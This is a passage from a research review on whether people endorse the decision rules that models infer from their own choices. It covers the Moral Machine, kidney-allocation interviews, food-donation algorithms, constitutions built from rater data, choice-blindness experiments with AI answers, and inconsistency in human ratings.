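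The forced answers make this tie-breaker look like a strong principle. The formula that reward models use converts odds of 87.7 to 12.3 into a score gap of about 2 in favour of women, but nearly everyone given a third option wanted no gap. The rule "save women" would predict the forced choices well, but most of the people who made them would probably reject it as a policy. Bigman and Gray make the same point about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If people had to choose between black and white victims, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean they wanted racist cars on the road.

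In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the wording of the first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that wording the third as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. They also argued that visitors to their site could have ignored age and chosen on other grounds, since every scenario varied at least two factors. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have vanished.

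The evidence on wording partly supports them. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) pointed out that ignoring sex or age doesn't tell a car what to do, so they gave 102 participants a concrete rule as the third option: stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the groups.

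| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a concrete impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole decline. People clearly rejected a rule based on sex in all three versions. Most also rejected a rule based on status, with 84.7% choosing the impartial option in the second version and 73.5% in the third. But once people could see what impartiality would involve, 58.8% wanted the car to save the child. The first survey therefore probably overstated how many people reject a rule based on age.

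Acceptance also depended on the impartial rule. Averaged over age, sex and status, 76.1% accepted staying on course, 67.0% a random choice and 61.1% alternation. People who choose a vague option such as "treat them equally" may therefore reject the particular policy a programmer writes to carry it out.

### Sliders set to each user's own choices

The reply to Bigman and Gray also reports a test that comes unusually close to showing people a rule inferred from their own choices. After 13 scenarios, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person. Each slider generally started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Visitors could then drag it to where they thought it should be. The midpoint meant the factor should make no difference.

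More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers data from 585,531 users. The final positions confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. The most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers, where the choices had shown only weak preferences. The sliders and choices clearly conflicted only on social status, where users had favoured people of high status in their choices but wanted equal treatment on the slider. The researchers concluded that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices.

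On this evidence, users accepted the inferred rule about age and rejected the one about status. But the 99% figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone rejected what the program inferred. According to Awad and colleagues, a session normally contained only two scenarios designed to compare ages, and two for each of the other personal features. An estimate from so few choices is bound to be poor, so many users may have been correcting the program's error rather than their own. They could also have moved a slider further in the direction it already leaned.

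The published analysis compares the overall patterns of choices and slider positions. It doesn't report how far people moved the sliders from their own estimates, which is needed to calculate a rate of endorsement. People who left a slider alone may have agreed with its position or may not have bothered to change it. Starting the sliders at random positions for some users would have helped to distinguish these cases.

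### Rules for allocating kidneys

A rule in the Moral Machine can be stated in a few words. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied decisions for which people described more complicated rules. In these interviews, the same ones that Flanigan and Si searched for signs of conflict, twenty members of the American public imagined helping a hospital set its policy on kidney transplants. They said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients three times and explained each choice. The profiles gave the years of life each patient would gain, their number of dependants, time spent waiting, weight, working hours and any serious crimes.

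Computer models of such choices commonly use the same kind of formula as policy capturing, with a fixed weight for each fact. Half of the participants described something that doesn't fit such a formula. One said it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Suppose that having any dependants is worth 10 points to this person and a second dependant adds nothing. A formula fitted equally to comparisons of none with one and of one with two will give each dependant about 5 points. The participant could stand by every choice and correctly say that the formula gives too few points to the first dependant and shouldn't give any to the second.

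Another participant looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close, but in a formula with fixed weights, enough dependants can outweigh any gap in years. Others counted children only if the children or the patient were young. Each of these people would have good reason to reject the fitted rule while standing by every choice. Their case differs from that of the participant who felt fooled by the lever.

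The evidence that weights shift between cases is mixed. One participant gave more weight to waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, saying that the two patients were more alike in other ways. Keswani and colleagues infer that the weight depends on the other facts. But even with fixed weights, waiting time has more influence on the choice when the patients are otherwise nearly equal, and the participant may have meant only that. The participant's reason also seems to be mistaken. Judging by other participants' remarks, the gap in years gained was about 5 in the second comparison and 10 in the third, and the gap in dependants was one in both. The participant may have been explaining the choice after making it, much as Cushman's participants did.

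During the interview, four of the 20 interviewees reversed their view on whether a fact was relevant, including one who began to consider working hours "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six expressed doubts about their decisions, and some of them wanted more information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that such doubt is common in this field, although earlier kidney studies generally looked only at strict preferences, according to *Indecision Modeling* (2020).

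Keswani and colleagues also asked participants to rate five descriptions of how they might have decided. Many thought weighing the facts by importance described them best, but couldn't give exact weights. When they described their strategy, many mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. A researcher who asks "is this your rule?" may therefore get an answer to "is this a good rule?", so it would be wise to ask them separately.

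The interviews show that a single simple formula can misdescribe people whose choices make sense to them. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers didn't fit a formula to each participant or show them one, and three choices would have been far too few to fit one. The researchers suggest combining rules with weights and adding short interviews to surveys, which would give a program a better chance of producing a rule that people recognise.

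### What carries over to ratings of AI answers

The results on answer format apply fairly directly to raters. A rater who must pick one of two equally good answers may choose the longer one to break the tie, and the reward model will learn to favor length. Flanigan and Si's formal results on forced comparisons suggest the same risk. For pairs that differ only in length, a developer could offer some raters the option "the difference in length shouldn't count". If the hypothetical rater mostly chose that option, the developer would have reason to think that the rule favoring length came partly from the answer format. The option would need careful wording, since raters might choose it because it sounds fair, without thinking about what a model that ignored length would write.

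Annotators are unlikely to reject inferred rules at the same rates as Moral Machine users. Many people know that they shouldn't value an executive's life above a homeless person's, and they may move a slider to the middle partly for that reason. Liking long answers carries little shame, so annotators might accept "prefer longer answers" more readily than Moral Machine users accepted a rule about status. A rule about flattery might embarrass them more. The results for age suggest that people will defend some inferred rules that official guidelines forbid.

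Explanations are also harder to check in chatbot data. Cushman and colleagues could tell whether a justification accounted for people's judgements because their paired cases differed in one respect. Two chatbot answers usually differ in dozens of ways, so a rater who picked the longer one can nearly always name another difference that fits the choice. To repeat the boxcar experiment, a developer would need altered answers like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, and would have to ask the people who chose between them to explain the pattern in their own choices.

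Raters also have a different task from the participants in these studies, who were judging what is permissible or setting a policy that would decide who lives. Both of those tasks call for reasons that other people could accept, while someone comparing two restaurant recommendations may only be reporting which one they liked. A rater might agree that they like long answers and still object to a chatbot that gives long answers to everyone, so a developer would have to say whether the rater is being asked to endorse a description of their own taste or a rule for the chatbot.

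## Studies that show people a model of their own choices

Other researchers have run versions of the Moral Machine's slider test that come closer to this report's question. They fitted a model to someone's choices, showed it to that person, and recorded whether the person recognised it, preferred it to an alternative or corrected it. The choices were about medical treatment, food donations, films and moral dilemmas. None of the studies showed people a model of their own ratings of chatbot answers, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether raters would endorse the rules that software infers from their labels.

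### Picking out one's own policy

Policy-capturing studies ask judges to put a number on the weight they give each factor, which is hard. A doctor may know that fever sways them more than a cough does without knowing whether it adds 25 points to their estimate or 40. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, used an easier test, which they had first tried in 1989. They showed judges a set of policies inferred from different people's judgments, and the judges could often pick out their own.

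Suppose a doctor's formula adds 40 points for fever and 15 for a cough. The doctor is shown it alongside two colleagues' formulas, one that adds 10 for fever and 45 for a cough, and one that adds 25 for each. The doctor can choose correctly just by knowing "I go mostly by fever." The test can therefore detect self-knowledge that numerical reports don't show, but only roughly, because the same doctor would also have picked a formula with 60 for fever and 5 for a cough. A correct choice is stronger evidence when the formulas are similar and when there are more of them, since guessing among three succeeds a third of the time.

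A correct choice also doesn't show that the judge approves of the policy. People can recognise something as their own and still dislike it, as many do with recordings of their voice.

Failure to recognise a policy is also hard to interpret. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from those of their contemporaries. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had derived statistically. If doctors have as much trouble recognising their own descriptions, their failure to recognise a statistical policy is weak evidence about whether it is right.

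A second experiment recorded which information 30 family doctors looked at before deciding. What they looked at resembled what they said had influenced them, but not the influences inferred by statistical analysis. The researchers suggest that doctors may know what they pay attention to without knowing what affects their decisions. Similarly, a rater who pays attention to the facts in every answer could recognise "prefers accurate answers" as their own rule, even if length usually determined their choice.

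Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, warns against always blaming the judge when the researcher's formula and the judge's own description don't match. Both are attempts to reconstruct the same process, and either may be wrong. He was commenting on *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a review in which Newell and Shanks ask that tests of awareness be sensitive enough to detect what people know. Showing people a finished policy helps make a test more sensitive because they don't have to put the policy into numbers themselves.

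### Two models of the same person

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people which model should represent them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. They wanted donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design the algorithm that suggests where each donation should go.

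Participants built two models. For the first, they judged 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. A program then fitted a formula with a fixed weight for each fact. For the second, they wrote rules that awarded points for each fact, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs so that the program could fit their weights again.

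Before the final comparison, each participant judged 50 new pairs. A researcher drew both models as graphs, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and told the participant how well each had predicted the new answers. The two of them then went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Finally, the participant said which model better represented their thinking. The session took 60 to 90 minutes, so participants had time to consider their choice.

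Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model learned from their choices and five chose the rules they had written. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so the count doesn't establish that people in general prefer one kind of model.

Many of those who chose the learned model said they had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the facts with more nuance, or preferred its gradual changes to the abrupt steps in their own rules.

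Four of the five who chose their written rules said these were better than the learned model at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. The learned model contained weights they disagreed with. For example, it might give steadily more credit to larger organisations. If someone's choices in 50 random pairs favour larger organisations even slightly, a formula with one weight per fact will include that trend, and someone who thinks size is irrelevant will see at once that it shouldn't be there.

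The fifth had a different objection. His learned model predicted 90% of his new answers and his written rules only 76%. He didn't dispute the model's accuracy, but he chose the rules because he didn't trust his own answers to the pairs and thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions. This is the study's clearest example of someone rejecting an accurate model of his own choices.

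By contrast, a member of staff favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but when she judged pairs, she thought about running the service and gave more weight to travel time. She liked the rules as an ideal that pushed her beyond her operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

Lee and colleagues give accuracy figures for 14 of the 15 people. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers and the written rules 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rules for three, with one tie. Since five people chose their written rules, at least two of them turned down a model that predicted their answers as well or better, so held-out accuracy would have been a poor guide to what those people endorsed.

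The study doesn't fully separate people's choices from their stated rules, because many participants retrained the learned model after writing their rules, and some had used the rules to make their choices more consistent. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't count, and then judged the next set of pairs with that in mind. This person's choices and rules had influenced each other, much as in reflective equilibrium. Participants also had only two models to choose from, so the ten who picked the learned one may have seen it only as the better of two imperfect accounts.

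People could also agree that a model was faithful without wanting it to have much influence. The final algorithm let everyone's models vote on each donation, and participants helped set how much each group's votes counted. Of the 15 who gave their views on this, 14 gave donors the lowest or joint-lowest weight. The donors agreed, since they have no part in the process once the food leaves their doors.

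### Inferences shown after each choice

The participants in the food study saw a finished model. *From Weights to Words* instead describes a system that shows its inferences after every choice, so the person can correct them immediately.

The three researchers at MIT who built it needed a list of qualities that people could read. They had a language model look at 100 pairs of options and suggest five reasons for choosing each side. The model then merged these reasons into ten named qualities, such as "humor intensity" for films and "tradition adherence" for moral dilemmas. The researchers used further comparisons by the language model to score every option on every quality, then found the direction in the options' embeddings that best matched each set of scores.

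A language model generated the list of possible reasons for people's choices, without using anyone's actual choices. This makes the list readable, but a reason that isn't on it can't come up. For instance, none of the ten film qualities concerns the actors or the director.

The researchers tested the system on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, answering either "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" or "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" A third of the participants only made choices. The others also saw three statements after each choice, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". One group could affirm or remove each statement, while the other could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

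The program selected the three qualities on which the two options differed most, relative to the largest difference it had found for each quality, and set the level by the size of the difference. Each statement was therefore based on a single choice, although it read like a general description of the person. Someone who picked a slapstick comedy over a war drama might be told that they loved humor and weren't into emotional depth, when they had passed on the drama only because they had already seen it. If they removed the second statement, they could have meant either that emotional depth didn't cause this choice or that the statement wasn't true of them in general, and the button didn't record which.

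The program then looked for the ten weights that minimised

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the feedback)²

Here the misfit is the same kind of penalty that trains a reward model, and λ keeps the weights small. The feedback score for each quality is the average level the person accepted, counting a removed statement as zero. Suppose humor came up after four choices, each time at "love", which is worth 2. If the person affirmed three of the statements and removed one, humor's feedback score would be 6/4, or 1.5. The constant μ sets how strongly these scores affect the weights, and if it is zero, only the choices count.

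For each person, the researchers measured how often the model predicted choices left out of the fitting, with and without the feedback. They did this with the settings used live during the experiment, and again with settings tuned on other participants. They also showed each person two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with the feedback and one from the model without it, and asked which was more accurate. The last column gives the average answer on a six-point scale, where a positive number means that people, on average, found the summary that used the feedback more accurate.

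| Group | People | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for summary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | 151 | +2.3 points | +1.1 points | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | -0.7 points | +0.1 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | 146 | +2.6 points | +0.5 points | +1.37 |

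With tuned settings, feedback improved prediction accuracy in three of the four groups, by up to 4.5 percentage points. People evidently knew something about their own preferences that their choices hadn't yet revealed. Feedback helped most after only a few choices, when many sets of weights still fit those choices, and helped less as people made more choices.

The paper doesn't say whether the program also set aside a person's feedback on the choice it was predicting. If it kept that feedback, part of these gains came from already having information about the choice, because the statements shown after a choice depend on which option the person picked. The first film group showed no gain, which suggests that such an effect wasn't large, at least there.

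### Summaries that people preferred without better predictions

The people who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the summary that used their feedback, though the feedback didn't improve predictions of their choices. The program used its live settings to produce the summaries that participants compared, and with those settings only the 1.8-point gain was large enough to rule out chance. In the other three groups, people preferred summaries from a model that was not detectably better at predicting their choices.

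People may have liked getting their own answers back. Someone who has removed "You love Action Intensity" four times will object to a summary with action at the top, whatever films they picked. Or the summaries may have been truer, and accuracy over 20 choices may be too imprecise a measure to show it.

The researchers' simulations give some support to the second explanation. They simulated people with known tastes who gave the right correction about 90% of the time, using the same settings as the live experiment. For films, this feedback improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the disappointing result for real participants is weak evidence that their corrections were wrong. For dilemmas, the simulated people gained 3.7 points by affirming or removing statements and 5.7 by changing the level, well above the 1.8 and 1.1 points for real participants. The researchers suggest that real people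 may systematically overstate some qualities and understate others. The comparison is rough because each condition had only 50 simulated people.

Participants also rated how accurately each model had predicted their choice on a new pair, usually one the models disagreed on. All four groups gave higher ratings to the model with feedback, by 0.43 to 0.81 points on a six-point scale. Since the pair was new, this is some evidence against the idea that people only liked seeing their own answers again. But each person rated just one prediction from each model.

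The experiment could have supplied the most direct measure so far of how often people reject a rule inferred from their own choice, but the paper doesn't report how many statements they removed. In the two groups that could affirm or remove statements, 297 people each saw three statements after each of 20 choices, for a total of 17,820 verdicts. The researchers have released the participants' data, which may show how many were removals. That number would need cautious interpretation, because the median film session lasted just under ten minutes and people can't have thought about each statement for long.

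The researchers also applied their method to chatbot answers, but didn't show the results to raters. From 50 answers, it produced 15 qualities, including conciseness, depth and structure. These captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, and overlapped more than the qualities for films and dilemmas did.

Because of this overlap, the hypothetical rater who picks long answers might see both "You love Depth" and "You aren't into Conciseness" after a typical choice. The rater could affirm the first and remove the second, although both describe the same pick. The developer would learn which description the rater is willing to endorse, but not which quality drove the choice.

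### Ten principles judged together and one at a time

A developer who wants a constitution has to ask people to judge a whole list of rules, and they may judge the list differently from the individual rules. Bell and colleagues found this difference when they tested Grounded Constitutional AI, their method based on raters' written reasons.

The method uses the reasons raters gave for particular picks in HelpSteer2 and people's general wishes for AI from the PRISM survey. A language model rewrites each statement as one or more principles, and the program groups similar ones. The language model then summarises the five most central principles in each group. For the HelpSteer2 half, the program keeps the principles that best predict the raters' picks. The survey half has no picks to predict, so the program keeps the groups whose principles are most alike, as a rough sign of agreement. Five principles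 from each half make up the constitution. For comparison, the researchers ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the HelpSteer2 picks alone and took ten principles.

Fifty-one people in the United States saw both lists, in random order. Of these, 41 personally preferred the grounded list and 10 preferred the list inferred from picks. For governing AI across the country, 40 chose the grounded list, 10 chose the inferred list, and one was undecided.

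Another 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each list, without seeing the lists. The grounded principles no longer had an advantage. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, they averaged 4.44 and the principles inferred from picks averaged 4.57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The inferred principles also scored slightly higher on fairness.

Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its parts work together, but a simpler explanation is that participants noticed what was missing from the inferred list. Its ten principles, inferred from choices, all concern clarity, detail, structure, politeness and helpfulness, and none mentions truth, bias or harm. "Directly answers the user's specific request" is fine on its own, but a constitution of only such principles looks negligent. The participants' reasons fit this explanation. Nineteen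 of the 51 mentioned factual accuracy when explaining their personal preference, and everyone who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness preferred the grounded list. In half of the explanations favouring the inferred list, participants said it would produce more direct answers.

People could therefore accept every rule inferred from their labels and still reject the rules as a summary of what they want. The missing principles may also have affected how models behaved. Bell and colleagues trained a small open model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the grounded list and in 37% of the answers from the other model. The two models scored about the same on a general knowledge test.

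The ratings of single principles also show how easily people agree with a well-worded rule. All 20 principles averaged above 4 out of 5 for personal agreement. One of them, "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", is close to a flattering version of "prefer the longer answer". Roughly 15 people rated it, and it averaged 4.54 for personal agreement and 4.14 as a principle for governing AI. If a developer showed the hypothetical rater only that wording, the rater would probably agree, but the developer would learn very little about whether the rater endorses favoring longer answers.

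These surveys resemble a rater's situation less than the other studies do, because the participants judged rules inferred from strangers' choices. The two lists also came from different data, since only the grounded list drew on PRISM. Principles such as "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" could easily have come from there. The 41 to 10 result therefore can't show that adding raters' reasons to their picks produces better rules. A third list, built from the HelpSteer2 picks and reasons without PRISM, would have tested that.

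Bell and colleagues treat their output as a candidate constitution. They scored principles that the people behind the data have never seen, and they say those people should discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone trains a model on it.

### The same decisions under an algorithm's name

Whether people object to a pattern also depends on whose they think it is. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants made decisions, then judged how much biases such as racial bias had influenced their own decisions and those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions.

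The algorithm could have exaggerated a mild bias, as a reward model can, but Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* describes a version of the study that rules this out. The researchers showed participants their own ratings but falsely attributed them to an algorithm. Participants still saw more bias in these ratings than in ratings presented as their own, even when they could earn a cash bonus by matching the bias judgement of another participant who had seen the same decisions.

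People judged the same ratings in two different ways, so at least one judgement was wrong. The wrong one was probably their judgement of themselves, because they were as able to see bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions, and were more lenient only towards their own. Perhaps people judge themselves by what they meant to do, but can judge anyone or anything else only by the pattern of decisions.

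Participants were more likely to see the influence of race in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, but this difference did not appear for factors they could defend. They were also more willing to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm.

Participants in this study saw decisions, not a rule stated in words. Still, a rater who reads "you prefer answers that flatter you" may well deny it, but readily agree that a model trained on their picks has learned to flatter and needs correcting. For the rule about length, the wording might matter less, since most people can think of a good reason to like a fuller answer. A developer could test this by giving each wording to half of the raters. If many more raters reject the rule when it describes the model, the developer shouldn't treat its acceptance by raters who read it as a description of themselves as permission to train on it.

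## Experiments on how reliable an endorsement is

Suppose a developer shows the invented rater the rule "prefer the longer answer" and the rater says, "Yes, that is my rule." The rater could mean that length drove the 30 picks, or that length ought to count. Either claim could be unreliable, because people are often wrong about what drove their choices and may agree that something ought to count without having thought about it.

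### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

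Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it rather than by recalling what did. The weave of a stocking seems a plausible reason to prefer it, unlike its place on the table. On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious and incorrectly otherwise.

To test the theory, Nisbett and a colleague had women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. People who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

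| Quality judged | Readers' explanations and the real effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | -0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers accurately reported what affected their judgements of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed those effects just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

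Each correlation covers only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. They also compare group averages, which can't show whether an individual reader knew how she differed from the others. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit they were no better at predicting what would matter than the participants were at reporting it. Some passers-by may also have denied the effect of position because admitting it would sound foolish.

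A rater's "no" may be as unreliable as a "yes". The rater might deny that length mattered because it sounds like a poor reason, or accept a rule that had no influence because it sounds like a good one. In another of the 1977 experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

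These experiments all tested claims about causes, so they can't show that a rater is wrong to say length should count. The developer needs other evidence to find out whether the rater consistently holds that standard.

### Defending the answer they rejected

A comparison of groups can't show that a particular person's explanation is false, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

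Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. They described the swapped faces with as much confidence and detail as the faces they had chosen, and some praised a feature that only the swapped face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so they hadn't lost track of it entirely. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. A year later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had been cited often but had not led to a lasting research programme.

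In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty participants recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After half of their picks, they saw a new page with a single answer, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. The table shows what they wrote.

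| Content of the explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

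Only the 42 explanations that fitted the rejected answer clearly show people defending something they had turned down. In 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had preferred. They may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a later questionnaire. Wu argues that noticing a swap without objecting makes no difference to a company that records only picks. But it does matter for endorsement, because someone who doesn't object to a false statement about their choice might do the same with a false rule, even if they know their own taste well.

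Wu's 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure (86% to 94%) is too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Participants couldn't compare the two answers side by side on the second page, so they had to rely on memory. Their picks matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close and gave them little to remember.

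The experiment also tested whether people remember a single choice, not whether they accept a rule. Someone can forget which of two answers they picked and still know that they like long answers. Wu cites a 2012 study of moral attitudes by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg that comes somewhat closer to testing endorsement. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes made to their stated views, and defended positions opposite to the ones they had taken. People thus seem to keep better track of their moral views than of their picks, but they still miss many changes.

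Wu also cites research in which swapping the face people had chosen for another influenced their later choices. If showing people a rule has a similar effect, a rater who reads "you prefer longer answers" may come to prefer them a little more. The developer would then have created some of the agreement they were trying to measure.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Some raters may have had no opinion to remember. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to many policy questions barely correlated with their answers to the same questions months earlier. He called such answers non-attitudes, because people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

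Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They distinguish both from measurement errors, such as a rater misreading the task. To tell these apart from genuine preferences, they suggest asking the same question later, rewording it, reordering the options and asking several questions about the same value. Someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer each time.

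Applying the repeated-question test to PRISM turned up 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. Of these, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as measurement errors. Only one seemed to reflect a real view that hadn't settled. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

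The score changes are real, but their labels depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk were classified that way. PRISM participants also scored several opening answers together, and a greeting might deserve a higher score beside a poor answer than beside a good one. Since the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

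In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that one of them judged equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The rate varied from 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor pair. Some raters may have seen real differences between the paired prompts.

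Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority verdict. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency = variance of their ratings within a type / variance expected in random groups of their ratings

A value near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a type of harm as between prompts in general. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that keeping only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 changed verdicts with the more consistent half of raters and 11 with the less consistent half, but don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

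The people excluded by this measure may still have had real opinions. Someone who considers a question about avoiding self-injury harmless and a request for instructions for self-injury very harmful will have a high variance within that type of request, because they are distinguishing between cases. The less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing them might remove random answers, or it might remove people who judge each request separately and are more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

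The researchers' warning about constitutions applies most directly to inferred rules. Most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", but some may never have considered what either principle would require, so their agreement may be a non-attitude. The researchers also treat "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as equivalent, but suspect that people would respond to them differently. They did not test either prediction. Different responses to the two honesty statements could also be reasonable, since a chatbot can withhold something without deceiving anyone.

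The warning is consistent with the high ratings that every principle received in the survey by Bell and colleagues, but it doesn't apply equally to every endorsement. The invented rater has just judged 40 pairs of answers and may have thought about length more than most people ever do. A rater who has seen only requests for recipes would be more likely to give an empty "yes" to a rule about respecting autonomy.

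### Principles that depend on the order of cases

Careful thought about moral principles may not solve the problem of empty agreement, even for professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in different orders. Some of the cases tested the doctrine of double effect, the intention principle from the boxcar study. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups', and it substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

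The boxcar cases show how this could happen. Suppose someone first judges Evan, who drops a man in front of the boxcar to stop it, and condemns him. They then judge Dennis, whose lever diverts the boxcar and also drops a man in its path. They might condemn Dennis too, to be consistent, and conclude that the difference between means and side effects doesn't matter. Someone who started with Dennis might excuse him, then condemn Evan and endorse the doctrine to explain the difference. Both would have reasoned sensibly from cases to a principle, but the order of the cases would have determined their conclusions.

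*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a later experiment that made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. A developer therefore can't rely on raters to say whether their own views are settled.

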